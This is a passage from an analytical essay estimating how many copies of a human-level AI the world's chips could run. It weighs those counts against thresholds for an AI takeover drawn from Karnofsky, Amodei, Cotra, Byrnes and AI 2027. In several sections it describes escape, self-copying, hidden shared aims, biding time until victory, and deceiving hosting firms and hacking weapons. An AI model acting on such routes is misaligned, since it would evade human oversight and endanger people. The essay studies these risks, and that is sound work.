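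Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated speed in arithmetic and 30% in moving data. With these corrections, a GB200 rack would generate about 400,000 tokens a second, and all 48,000 racks of both kinds would together generate 20 billion.

Output falls sharply with longer requests, to 6 billion tokens a second when requests are 25,000 tokens long and 500 million when they are 128,000. The longest requests contain 16 times as much text as the shortest, and the model has to read all of it to write the same 1,000 tokens. The model also compares each token with the ones before it, so each token takes more arithmetic as the text grows. Each user's cache grows from about 280 megabytes to 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to fetch it again for every new token. Together, these effects reduce output fortyfold between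 the shortest requests and the longest.

Long requests are the ones that matter for takeover, because an agent on a long task has to keep track of its instructions, its files and what it has already tried. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that this kind of work now dominates the traffic on commercial AI systems. It also gives a reason to think 500 million is too low. In its test of agentic coding, more than 95% of the input was already in the cache, because an agent's next request mostly repeats its last one. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so its estimate includes a lot of computation for processing input that real agents could skip. The chips would still have to fetch the large cache for each token.

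### From tokens to human-equivalents

500 million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day, and 20 billion a second is 1,700 trillion a day. Dividing these daily totals by the tokens in a human working day gives the number of human-equivalents. For the tokens in a working day, the table uses 240,000, based on the speed of human thought, and 0.8 million and 8 million, the low and high ends of the range GPT-5 needed on software tasks.

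| Tokens in each request | Output per second | At the speed of thought | At 0.8 million tokens a day | At 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 54 million | 5.4 million |

The full range is from about 5 million to 7 billion human-equivalents, but the top is implausible because it requires AIs that do a day's work in short exchanges without wasting any tokens. The software rates come from tasks that need longer contexts, so the lower right of the table, which ranges from 5 million to 650 million, is a better guide.

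All these figures cover one model on 40% of the world's computing power. Including the other 60% would multiply them by less than 2.5, since many of the remaining chips are older. The figures would be lower for a stronger model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs customers 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit. If so, GPT-5.5 would be nearly four times as expensive to run as Kimi K2.6, and the same chips could run about a quarter as many copies.

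Actual use provides a check. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input. If the ratio of input to output was eight to one, they were generating about 550 million tokens a second. That would match the output of 6 million to 60 million people on software tasks. Much of that output surely came from small models writing search summaries, so few of these human-equivalents could have helped with a takeover.

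Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents instead of converting from tokens. By agents they mean sessions of a model that run without a break, and they compare agents' hours with people's. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, currently limits chip production, so they use projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run.

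According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the available chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using today's best models. Running every hour of the week, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, roughly the world's population.

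These totals cover chips made through 2027, while Epoch AI's May model stops at the end of 2025, but the two are fairly consistent. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed users will tolerate, 500 million tokens a second would keep about 14 million long-context agents running. If capacity grew 3.4 times a year, it could run about 165 million by the end of 2027, near the top of Li and Bye's range for the best models. They warn that hours don't measure the quality of the work, so their agent count needs the same discount as a count of any other copies that cannot yet do a whole job.

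### Growth in the supply

The growth rate of 3.4 times a year comes from the Epoch AI model and applies when the AI being run and the length of requests stay the same. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the speed of their memory by a factor of 4.1. In the long run, the slower of the two determines the rate.

More recent measurements suggest that the number of copies the chips could run has grown faster than that. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The figures differ because of how Li rates the chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and newer chips have improved a great deal on the first two.

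An estimate of the number of agents based on FLOP/s alone would therefore have missed much of the growth. Growth of 2.6 times a year compounds to about 7 times over two years, while 4.6 times a year compounds to about 21 times. The faster rate covers only one year and may not last, because as memory improves, arithmetic becomes the limit again for more kinds of work and further gains in memory help less.

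*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The stock cannot grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should slow towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth picks up. Even that would be faster than the AI 2027 forecast requires. To go from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to the forecast 100 million at the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

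The cost of AI chips and data centres may later slow the growth in computing power. Spending on them was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this spending more than doubled every year. That would be feasible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

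### Efficiency

Better software lets the same chips run more copies. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. They placed many benchmarks on a common scale to compare models from different years, an approach Epoch AI now uses for its capabilities index.

A sixfold gain in efficiency does not necessarily allow six times as many copies. Such gains let a developer reach a given level of ability with less training, so capable models arrive sooner, but the number of copies depends on how much hardware each one needs to run. Some methods only make models more efficient to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which raises a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Other methods, such as having a model reason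 at length before it answers, improve ability but require more computation to run.

Aschenbrenner expected both kinds of efficiency to improve at the same rate. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, guessed more cautiously in 2024 that running a model would become ten times as efficient by 2030, a gain of about 1.5 times a year. If chip capacity grows 3.4 times a year, Todd's rate would multiply the number of copies of a given ability that could run by about 5 each year, while a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would multiply it by about 20.

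The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year, according to a summary in Epoch AI's list of economic research. Part of that comes from cheaper chips, and part may come from companies accepting lower profits. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds that prices have fallen considerably less for models that anyone may download and host. Many firms compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The slower fall is therefore probably the better guide to how quickly copies get cheaper.

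Efficiency gains at a fixed level of ability also apply to older models first. Developers put some of the compute they save into larger models and longer reasoning, so copies of less capable models can be plentiful while copies of the most capable ones stay scarce. A takeover that needed the best available AI would therefore have far fewer copies than the totals given for Kimi K2.6.

### The share that hostile AIs could control

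Everything so far concerns how many copies could exist, but a takeover depends on the hostile share, the fraction of the world's AI computing power that the AIs attempting it would control. In the early days, the speed at which a capable model spreads beyond its developer's chips would set an upper limit on that share, and opinions differ on how fast that would be.

Byrnes expects a model that could do any remote job to be running on most of the world's chips within months. The model might escape and copy itself, someone might steal or leak it, or competitors might build their own. Even if none of this happened, its developer could turn computing power directly into revenue, and so could outbid every other customer for rented chips. If two companies had such models, they would bid against each other, and the chips would run capable AIs whichever company won.

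Other forecasters expect the model to stay confined for longer, so they base their estimates on the chips its developer already has. Much of the world's computing power is committed under long contracts. Rivals want their chips for their own models, and a government that considered the model a national security matter might forbid running it on outside machines. Customers would also need time to decide what to buy, which would limit how quickly the developer could raise money for more chips. An AI that had only just reached human level might not be capable enough to escape. On this view, two or three companies with similar models would double or triple the number of copies, a much smaller increase than if the model could run on all the world's chips.

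Byrnes accepts that tight security and voluntary restraint could close off some of these routes, but thinks less careful developers would catch up within months. A halt in chip production, for instance because of a war over Taiwan, would not prevent the spread either, since the model could run on existing chips.

The chip market in 2026 provides some evidence on both sides. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal also includes part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The hourly price of renting a chip has risen by around 30%. So a rival will rent out its chips if the offer is high enough, as Byrnes's argument requires.

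But gaining a larger share of the world's chips takes years. Anthropic's new agreements with Amazon and Google add capacity over several years. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the two companies together had 20% of the world's chips and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would need about two and a half years to reach 40% and about five to reach 80%. A model that could replace any remote worker would earn far more than today's models, so its developer could expand faster. The developer would still have to wait for other customers' contracts to run out, unless it could pay enough to break them.

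A national security rule that kept an American model on American soil might still leave it most of the world's chips. In the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The copies of a widely used model also wouldn't necessarily all be hostile. If every copy had the same hidden aim, they might all turn hostile at once, and the hostile share would equal the model's market share. If one group of copies escaped while the rest kept working for people, the hostile share might be well under 1%.

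Based on the long-context estimates, the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have supported about 14 million to 135 million human-equivalents, assuming they were all as efficient as Nvidia's newest. A company with 10% to 15% of those chips could have run 1.4 million to 20 million, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of 7 million for OpenAI. Escaped copies running on 1% of the chips would have amounted to 140,000 to 1.35 million human-equivalents.

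## Thresholds taken from the size of the human workforce

The world's chips at the end of 2025 could have done the work of perhaps 14 million to 135 million people. Many writers compare such numbers with the human workforce. The idea is that if AIs could do as much work as humanity, they could probably also plan, build and fight as well as humanity. Some use the comparison to show how large an AI population could become, and others to show how small one would be today.

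### A population the size of humanity

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines that a developer trains the first human-level AI around 2036. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train such a system and to run it. He assumes 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy, and divides one by the other:

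**10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds**

That is about 300 million years, so the computing power that trained the system could run 300 million copies for a year each.

The result is so large because the assumed training run would take about 32 million H100s running at full speed for a year. That is more than chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. The same division gives far fewer copies for a smaller model. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP for training, and each copy needed as much computing power as GPT-5 does at the speed of human thought, the same amount of computation would run only 600,000 to 4 million copies for a year.

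Karnofsky also assumes that each copy needs little computing power to run, a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate would cut the 300 million copies to 30 million. But he points out that if human-level AI arrived after 2036, as the report's central estimates imply, there would be even more copies.

He writes that the 300 million copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. They would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. If they ran day and night, they would be equivalent to 900 million human workers, or 18% of the working-age population.

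A population of 300 million copies is still well below what Karnofsky calls a civilisation-level problem, which is a population "in the same ballpark" as all humans or larger. There were 7.9 billion people when he wrote, about 26 times the number of copies. He treats the 300 million as a starting point and expects the copies to multiply in two ways. They could earn money as scientists, programmers or traders and use it to buy or rent more hardware. They could also find ways to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware would run more copies, which could then do more research.

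Renting chips could not close the gap by itself. A developer with 15% of the world's chips, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, could run less than seven times as many copies even if it rented every other chip in the world. The remaining factor of four would have to come from new chips or better software. Both are plausible but take time, and people run the factories that make new chips.

Karnofsky expects people to make most of the AI copies, because it would be profitable. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while companies and armies give them more to do. Like rebels in a civil war, they hold off attacking until they have a real chance of winning. The AI population could then reach billions before anyone treated it as an enemy.

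He defends the threshold with an analogy. He asks readers to imagine highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming, but they would probably also be alarmed by a tenth as many, so the analogy gives no reason to put the threshold at the size of humanity rather than well below it.

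### A country of geniuses

A much smaller population could be a threat if its members were more capable. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei supposes that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027, with 50 million people who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. It can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He thinks a competent security official might call it the most serious national security threat in a century, and that it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world, by military means or through influence, if it chose to.

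Amodei's 50 million is about 0.6% of humanity and a sixth of Karnofsky's starting figure. Speed makes up much of the difference, since 50 million minds working at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million people. The difference in skill is harder to quantify. A plan that only a genius could devise might be worth more than the labour of any number of ordinary workers, or it might fail for lack of equipment. He offers the figure as an illustration and does not claim that 5 million geniuses would be harmless.

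It is unclear whether existing chips could support such a country. Fifty million minds running at ten times the speed Epoch AI uses for human thought would produce about 4 billion tokens a second. Judging by how fast Nvidia's newest chips run Kimi K2.6, that would have taken about 8% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 if the geniuses worked in short exchanges, and more than three times the world's total if they worked on long tasks. A model smarter than Nobel laureates would probably also take more computing power to run than Kimi K2.6.

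The geniuses would have no bodies, which Amodei considers the best counterargument. He replies that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design or build robots. He also doubts that they would need to be physically present, because people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. But those people usually act for an employer or a government whose authority they accept, and AIs attempting a takeover would have to buy, fake or inherit that authority.

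### A small fraction of human labour

Writers who expect slower change have used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. One sceptical calculation from 2023 valued the world's AI hardware at less than $75 billion. At about $30,000 per H100, that was at most 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which could together do 10^22 FLOP/s at an optimistic 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. If human-level AI needed 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, like Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the world could run 10 million copies, against a human workforce of about 3 billion. Even if each copy did the work of 10 to 100 people, because AIs might be as productive as the best workers and never sleep, AI labour would have been smaller than human labour.

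In *Compute as People*, Milkweed reaches a similar result from the price of AI work. In METR's tests, about $80 spent on AI models bought work that would have taken human experts 13 hours, or roughly $6 for each hour of human labour. Milkweed estimates that $6 pays for half an hour on an H100, so one H100 can do the work of about two people. Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to do the work of 8 million people. The world has about a billion knowledge workers, so even if AI could do every white-collar task, those chips could have replaced only about 1% of them.

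The conversion from dollars to chip time depends heavily on the assumed price of an hour on an H100, about $12. At $3 an hour, the same $6 would pay for two hours instead of half an hour, and the estimate would fall from 8 million workers to 2 million. On the other hand, part of what customers pay for AI is profit, so the work may take less chip time than the full price would buy.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimates how many AI employees could work 40 hours a week, each writing 100 tokens a second. It assumes that the world has 6 million chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 and that 60% of them are running models. Eight chips can serve 15 employees at once with some capacity to spare for busy periods, which gives 6.8 million employees, equivalent to 0.7% of knowledge workers. As a check, the site divides the AI industry's annual revenue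 of about $90 billion by the annual cost of one employee's tokens, which gives 5 million to 9 million employees.

At 100 tokens a second, one of these AI employees writes 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day. Judging by GPT-5's token use on software tasks, that is as much work as between a third of a person and three and a half people would do in a day. 01.me suggests that these employees are 10 to 100 times as productive as a person at writing code and documents, but no better than a person at operating ordinary desktop software, because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task.

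All these estimates use chip counts that are now too low. The table applies each writer's method to the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were working at the end of 2025. The last column counts each copy as three human workers, since the chips can run around the clock.

| Estimate | Original count | Workforce used for comparison | Copies on 16 million H100-equivalents | Human-equivalents |
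|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | 300 million (6%) | 5 billion people of working age | 160 million | 480 million (10%) |
| Sceptical calculation, 2023 | 10 million (0.3%) | 3 billion workers | 64 million | 190 million (6%) |
| Milkweed | 8 million (0.8%) | 1 billion knowledge workers | 32 million | 96 million (10%) |
| 01.me | 6.8 million (0.7%) | 1 billion knowledge workers | 18 million | 54 million (5%) |

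The percentages in the last column are close together partly by chance, because the writers chose different workforces for comparison and their numbers of human-equivalents differ by a factor of nine. Still, AI labour that was 1% or less of human labour a few years ago would have reached 5% to 10% by the end of 2025. If the stock of chips tripled again in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, the range is now about 15% to 30%. The 2023 argument has also lost its safety margin, since multiplying its updated figure of 64 million copies by the same 10 to 100 gives 640 million to 6.4 billion, and the upper end is twice the human workforce.

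These figures assume AIs that can do every part of the jobs in question, which current models can't. All except 01.me's also count every working chip, including those that developers need for research and those that run recommendation systems. 01.me leaves out the 40% of chips that it assumes are not running models.

Milkweed expected the share to rise quickly, from 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. That forecast assumes the cost of running models keeps falling at least tenfold a year. The price of GPT-4-style output had fallen from roughly $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in less than two years. 01.me forecasts parity in 2030, largely because it expects developers to use efficiency gains to build better models until 2028, and only then to make models cheaper.

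The second assumption is more realistic for a takeover that needs the best available models, since cheap copies of GPT-4 would not help. Li and Bye's projection for the end of 2027 falls between the two forecasts. They project the equivalent of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which would be 14% to 70% of the billion knowledge workers.

### Workers, soldiers and machines

Milkweed and the 2023 sceptics were asking how soon AI could transform the economy, so it made sense to compare AI labour with all human labour. But in a takeover, most of the workforce would not fight back. Hairdressers, accountants and farm workers have no special means of stopping a hostile AI, and most of their time goes into feeding, housing and looking after themselves and others. An AI population could put a far larger share of its effort into one project.

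Soldiers, police, officials, security engineers and data centre staff would be the people most directly involved in a defence. Karnofsky notes in an appendix to his Cold Takes essay that AIs might take control of human weapons if they greatly outnumbered the people working on cybersecurity. That would take far fewer AIs than outnumbering humanity, so on this view a threshold in the billions is too high, perhaps by a factor of hundreds.

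The comparison with the US armed forces is also misleading because labour is different from military power. US military personnel have ships, aircraft, ammunition and bases. Three hundred million copies on a server have none of these, so they could not hold territory just by outnumbering soldiers by more than 100 to one. They could try to hack weapons, persuade people to use weapons on their behalf, or build their own, but each depends on something other than the number of copies.

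Economists face a similar problem when they estimate what a huge AI workforce would produce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if labour grows much faster than factories, roads and other physical capital, each extra worker adds less. Suppose capital stays fixed and output rises with the 0.6 power of labour, which is close to a common textbook assumption. Ten times as many workers would produce only about four times as much, and 10% more workers would produce about 6% more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that once AI has automated human labour, growth is limited by how fast the economy's machines and buildings can produce more machines and buildings.

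This matters less for work that needs little equipment. Finding security flaws, writing persuasive messages and trading on financial markets require little besides computers, so extra copies could stay useful for longer. A takeover that relied on hacking and persuasion would therefore gain more from a large AI population than one that relied on making weapons.

The chips are physical capital too, and they are hard to hide. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could set up a headquarters safe from shutdown, perhaps underground, and that a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population. That looks doubtful on today's hardware. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, 300 million copies need 30 million H100s. 01.me puts an AI chip's power draw at 700 watts, so the chips alone would use 21 gigawatts, about twice what the site estimates is available for running language models worldwide. Better chips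 would use less power, and the AIs could spread out over many sites or hide on servers that people believed were under human control. But a secret population would probably have to be far smaller than humanity, at least at first.

### Putting 300 million copies to work

A developer probably also couldn't find useful work for so many copies within a year. If a trading firm gained a million employees overnight, somebody would have to decide what each of them should do, who should report to whom, and how to stop them from duplicating work or making conflicting promises to customers. A million drones watching a city, or a thousand robots in a mine, may be easier to direct because they all do much the same thing, but the developer would first have to build the hardware.

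Scientific research may be easier to divide up, and the copies could manage one another. Human-level AI might also arrive gradually, after companies had spent years learning to organise large numbers of weaker systems. These are good reasons to expect the management problem to shrink, but these changes would do less to shorten the delays that follow an invention. A new drug or machine has to go through prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing before it earns anything, and the AI developer might be ahead of its rivals for only six months to two years. Investors could lend money against a valuable invention before it reached the market, but they would want time to examine it.

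These delays weaken Karnofsky's account of how the copies would multiply, because they slow the flow of money into new hardware. They weaken it most if the AIs make their money from physical products. Software and trading would bring in money sooner, but hundreds of millions of copies looking for profitable trades would soon compete with one another.

International rivalry might also change what the copies did. A government that feared another country's AI would probably want the chips for weapons, surveillance or an even stronger AI, and might do little commercial research. It might also protect the system in a hardened site with its own power supply and a staff trained to keep outsiders away. If the AI turned hostile, it would already have the headquarters that Karnofsky thinks it would otherwise have to acquire by stealth, and would not have needed hundreds of millions of copies to get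 it.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs' plan for acquiring a headquarters depends little on such numbers. They recruit human allies, exploit security holes, rent servers under other people's names and deceive the companies that run them. These steps depend more on skill and secrecy than on the number of AIs. Karnofsky thinks a single escaped AI might be able to start the process. His large numbers matter more afterwards, when the AIs have to out-produce and overpower people who know they are under attack.

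### A supply chain without people

A takeover by AIs that meant to kill everyone would need more of them than it takes to win, because they would first have to reach Cotra's milestone of self-sufficiency. *Counting AGIs* estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI there would be. In a comment on it, Byrnes asks whether most of the world's chips could run enough AIs to keep a complete supply chain going.

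The human workforce is probably an upper limit for this threshold. Many of its 3 billion members teach, nurse, cook or sell things to other people, and AIs would need none of that. They would still need a lot of other work done. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To keep increasing their numbers, the AIs would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power plants. They might have to protect all this from geomagnetic storms, or from the heat and pollution of their own factories.

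Whether the existing chips would be enough depends on how much computing power each AI needs. Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These could run 20 million minds if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith estimates, or 200 million at Byrnes's estimate of 10^14. Either number would cover the millions of bodies in Cotra's estimate, but 20 million might be too few if machines also had to replace the tens of millions of people Lee thinks the AIs would need.

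Byrnes expects the requirement to be small. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He imagines a ruined world that contains one AI server, a solar cell and one remote-controlled robot. The robot builds another from salvaged car parts, then the two build two more. After 23 doublings there would be more than 8 million robots. But if each robot needed 10,000 chips, which is his extreme case, all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have controlled only about 2,000.

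The number of robots may be a tighter limit than the number of chips. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed what would happen if production of capable humanoid robots doubled every year. Cotra believes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and that their poor "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. Starting from 10,000 a year, annual doubling would bring the total to 5 million robots in nine years and 50 million in a little over twelve. A tenfold disagreement about how many robots the AIs need therefore changes the timing by only about three years.

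Yet their forecasts are decades apart. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20. He doubts that the doubling has begun, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow does not replace a worker. He points to Starship, whose small delivery robots already seemed to work well when he visited the company six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

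Lee also suspects that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs to do those jobs by then because doing so would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. If Lee is right, a billion copies might do little better than a million at first, because none of them would have details such as the settings of a particular machine in Taiwan.

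## Thresholds taken from the number of AI researchers

Even if AIs could not yet do the work of all humanity, they might be able to do the work of AI researchers and design better systems, which could supply whatever else a takeover required. On this view, the threshold is the number of AI researchers in the world, which is small.

### A small profession

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most advanced models, had about 10,000 employees in total, not all of whom do research. Broader counts of the people behind recent progress range from thousands to tens of thousands. The differences between these counts are small compared with the human workforce of 3 billion, which is 300,000 times the laboratories' staff. Amodei's country of geniuses would outnumber that staff by 5,000 to one.

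Matching so few people would take little hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate was that OpenAI could run 7 million human-equivalents on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 human-equivalents would need about 700 H100-equivalents. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval they would need 12,000, still less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Davidson's figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 was already 30 times the laboratories' staff in 2023, but GPT-4 could not do a researcher's job. If numbers alone were enough to threaten a takeover, the scarcity of chips would already have stopped protecting against one.

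OpenAI reports that until June 2026 its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, and that by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But an hour of an agent's time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of cases.

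*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why extra copies can't make up for missing skills. In the model, better technology raises the amount of research each chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so more of one kind of work does little to relieve a shortage of another. For example, a million copies that write excellent code but can't judge what code is worth writing will soon have to wait for humans to decide.

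### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the number of AI researchers. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its rivals by a few months and concentrates on automating its own research. The hardware figures come from the AI 2027 compute forecast, which projects that the leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers throughout 2027, up from about 1% in 2024.

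| Quarter of 2027 | Company's H100-equivalents | Copies doing research | Tokens per second, per copy | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 million | 300,000 | 230 | 4 times normal |
| Second | 9 million | 400,000 | 290 | 10 times |
| Third | 12 million | 500,000 | 360 | 50 times |
| Fourth | 15 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000 times |

The forecast's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, which it equates to 500 words a second. The table's 600,000 copies would each produce only about 320 words a second, so the summary implies about 2.6 times as much text in total. Multiplying copies by speed, and then by three because 24 hours holds three working days, gives the equivalent of 150 million humans for the summary and 58 million for the table. Both figures are thousands of times the staff of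 today's laboratories, but no more than 5% of the human workforce.

A speed of 10 in the last column means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in ten weeks without AI. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so making algorithmic progress ten times faster speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

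The scenario's copy counts are a little lower than the table's. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research. By June there are 250,000 copies and progress is ten times as fast, though that speed would halve if the remaining human researchers left. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a better model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed, and progress is 50 times as fast.

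Between March and September, the number of copies rises by half and their speed by two thirds, but their effect on research grows more than twelvefold. Most of that gain must come from greater ability, since Agent-3 is a superb programmer with mediocre judgement about which experiments to try, while Agent-4 is better at research than any human. So even in the scenario that relies most on AI researchers, the number of copies explains little of the gain.

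The forecast's chip totals have been fairly accurate so far. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, though not all were in use yet. The leading company was forecast to have an average of 1 million during 2025, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's stock that year at about 1.1 million. The forecast average for the leading company in 2026 was 4 million. If OpenAI's stock grows fourfold over the year, as Epoch AI expected, its average will be about 3.7 million.

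Progress in AI itself was at first slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. In August, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, put it at 70% to 90%.

### Copies and speed

In a count of human-equivalents, fifty copies at human speed equal one copy at fifty times human speed. That is about right for proofreading a million documents, but much of research has to happen in order. Researchers must see the result of one experiment before designing the next, and a large team also loses time to meetings and duplicated work.

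*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the same distinction. When a researcher gets ten times as much done with AI, it is as if they lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Gaining nine colleagues would help less, because ten people never achieve ten times as much as one. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has.

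Economists usually represent this by raising labour to a power below one:

**research effort = labour^λ**

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call λ (lambda) a "parallelization penalty". If λ is 1 there is no penalty, and the lower it is, the less each additional worker adds. If the number of researchers rises from 10,000 to a million, research effort rises about 40-fold when λ is 0.8 and tenfold when λ is 0.5, instead of a hundredfold. Fifty copies at ordinary speed do as much research as one copy at 23 times that speed if λ is 0.8, or at 7 times that speed if λ is 0.5.

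The penalty for extra copies doesn't apply to extra speed, as long as the work is all thinking. If every member of a team thinks thirty times as fast, the team does a month of work, including meetings, in a day. Effort is then speed multiplied by copies^λ.

But running copies faster takes much more hardware per copy. The AI 2027 forecast gives an example using a purpose-built chip with nearly 18 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, which leaves room for the working memory of 440 copies. A thousand of these chips could therefore run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. To make the copies faster, the developer could spread each model over ten chips and let only ten copies share it, which would give 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be 1/440 as many, so the chips' total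 output would fall by a factor of about 15.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on λ:

| Use of the same 1,000 chips | Copies | Relative speed | Effort if λ = 0.5 | Effort if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 1 | 660 | 33,000 |
| A few fast copies | 1,000 | 30 | 950 | 7,500 |

The thousand fast copies get more research done than the 440,000 slow ones under the heavier penalty, but less than a quarter as much under the lighter one. A developer would probably choose a number and speed in between, and the forecast's projected average through 2027 is around 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed. A company with only a thousand copies might still be closer to a burst of progress than the number of copies alone would indicate.

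### Experiments need chips too

A researcher who thinks fifty times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In machine learning, people often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training uses the same scarce chips that the copies run on. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company could have far more AI researchers than human ones and make little more progress than before.

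The scenario accounts for this. In the forecast, OpenBrain raises the share of its chips used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. It keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6%, because further copies would have too few chips to test their ideas on. This shortage is also why Agent-4's vast workforce speeds up progress only 50 times.

Sceptics think the limit would come much sooner. Tom Davidson sets out their argument, and his answer to it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It uses a standard formula for combining two inputs, here with equal weight on each:

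**pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

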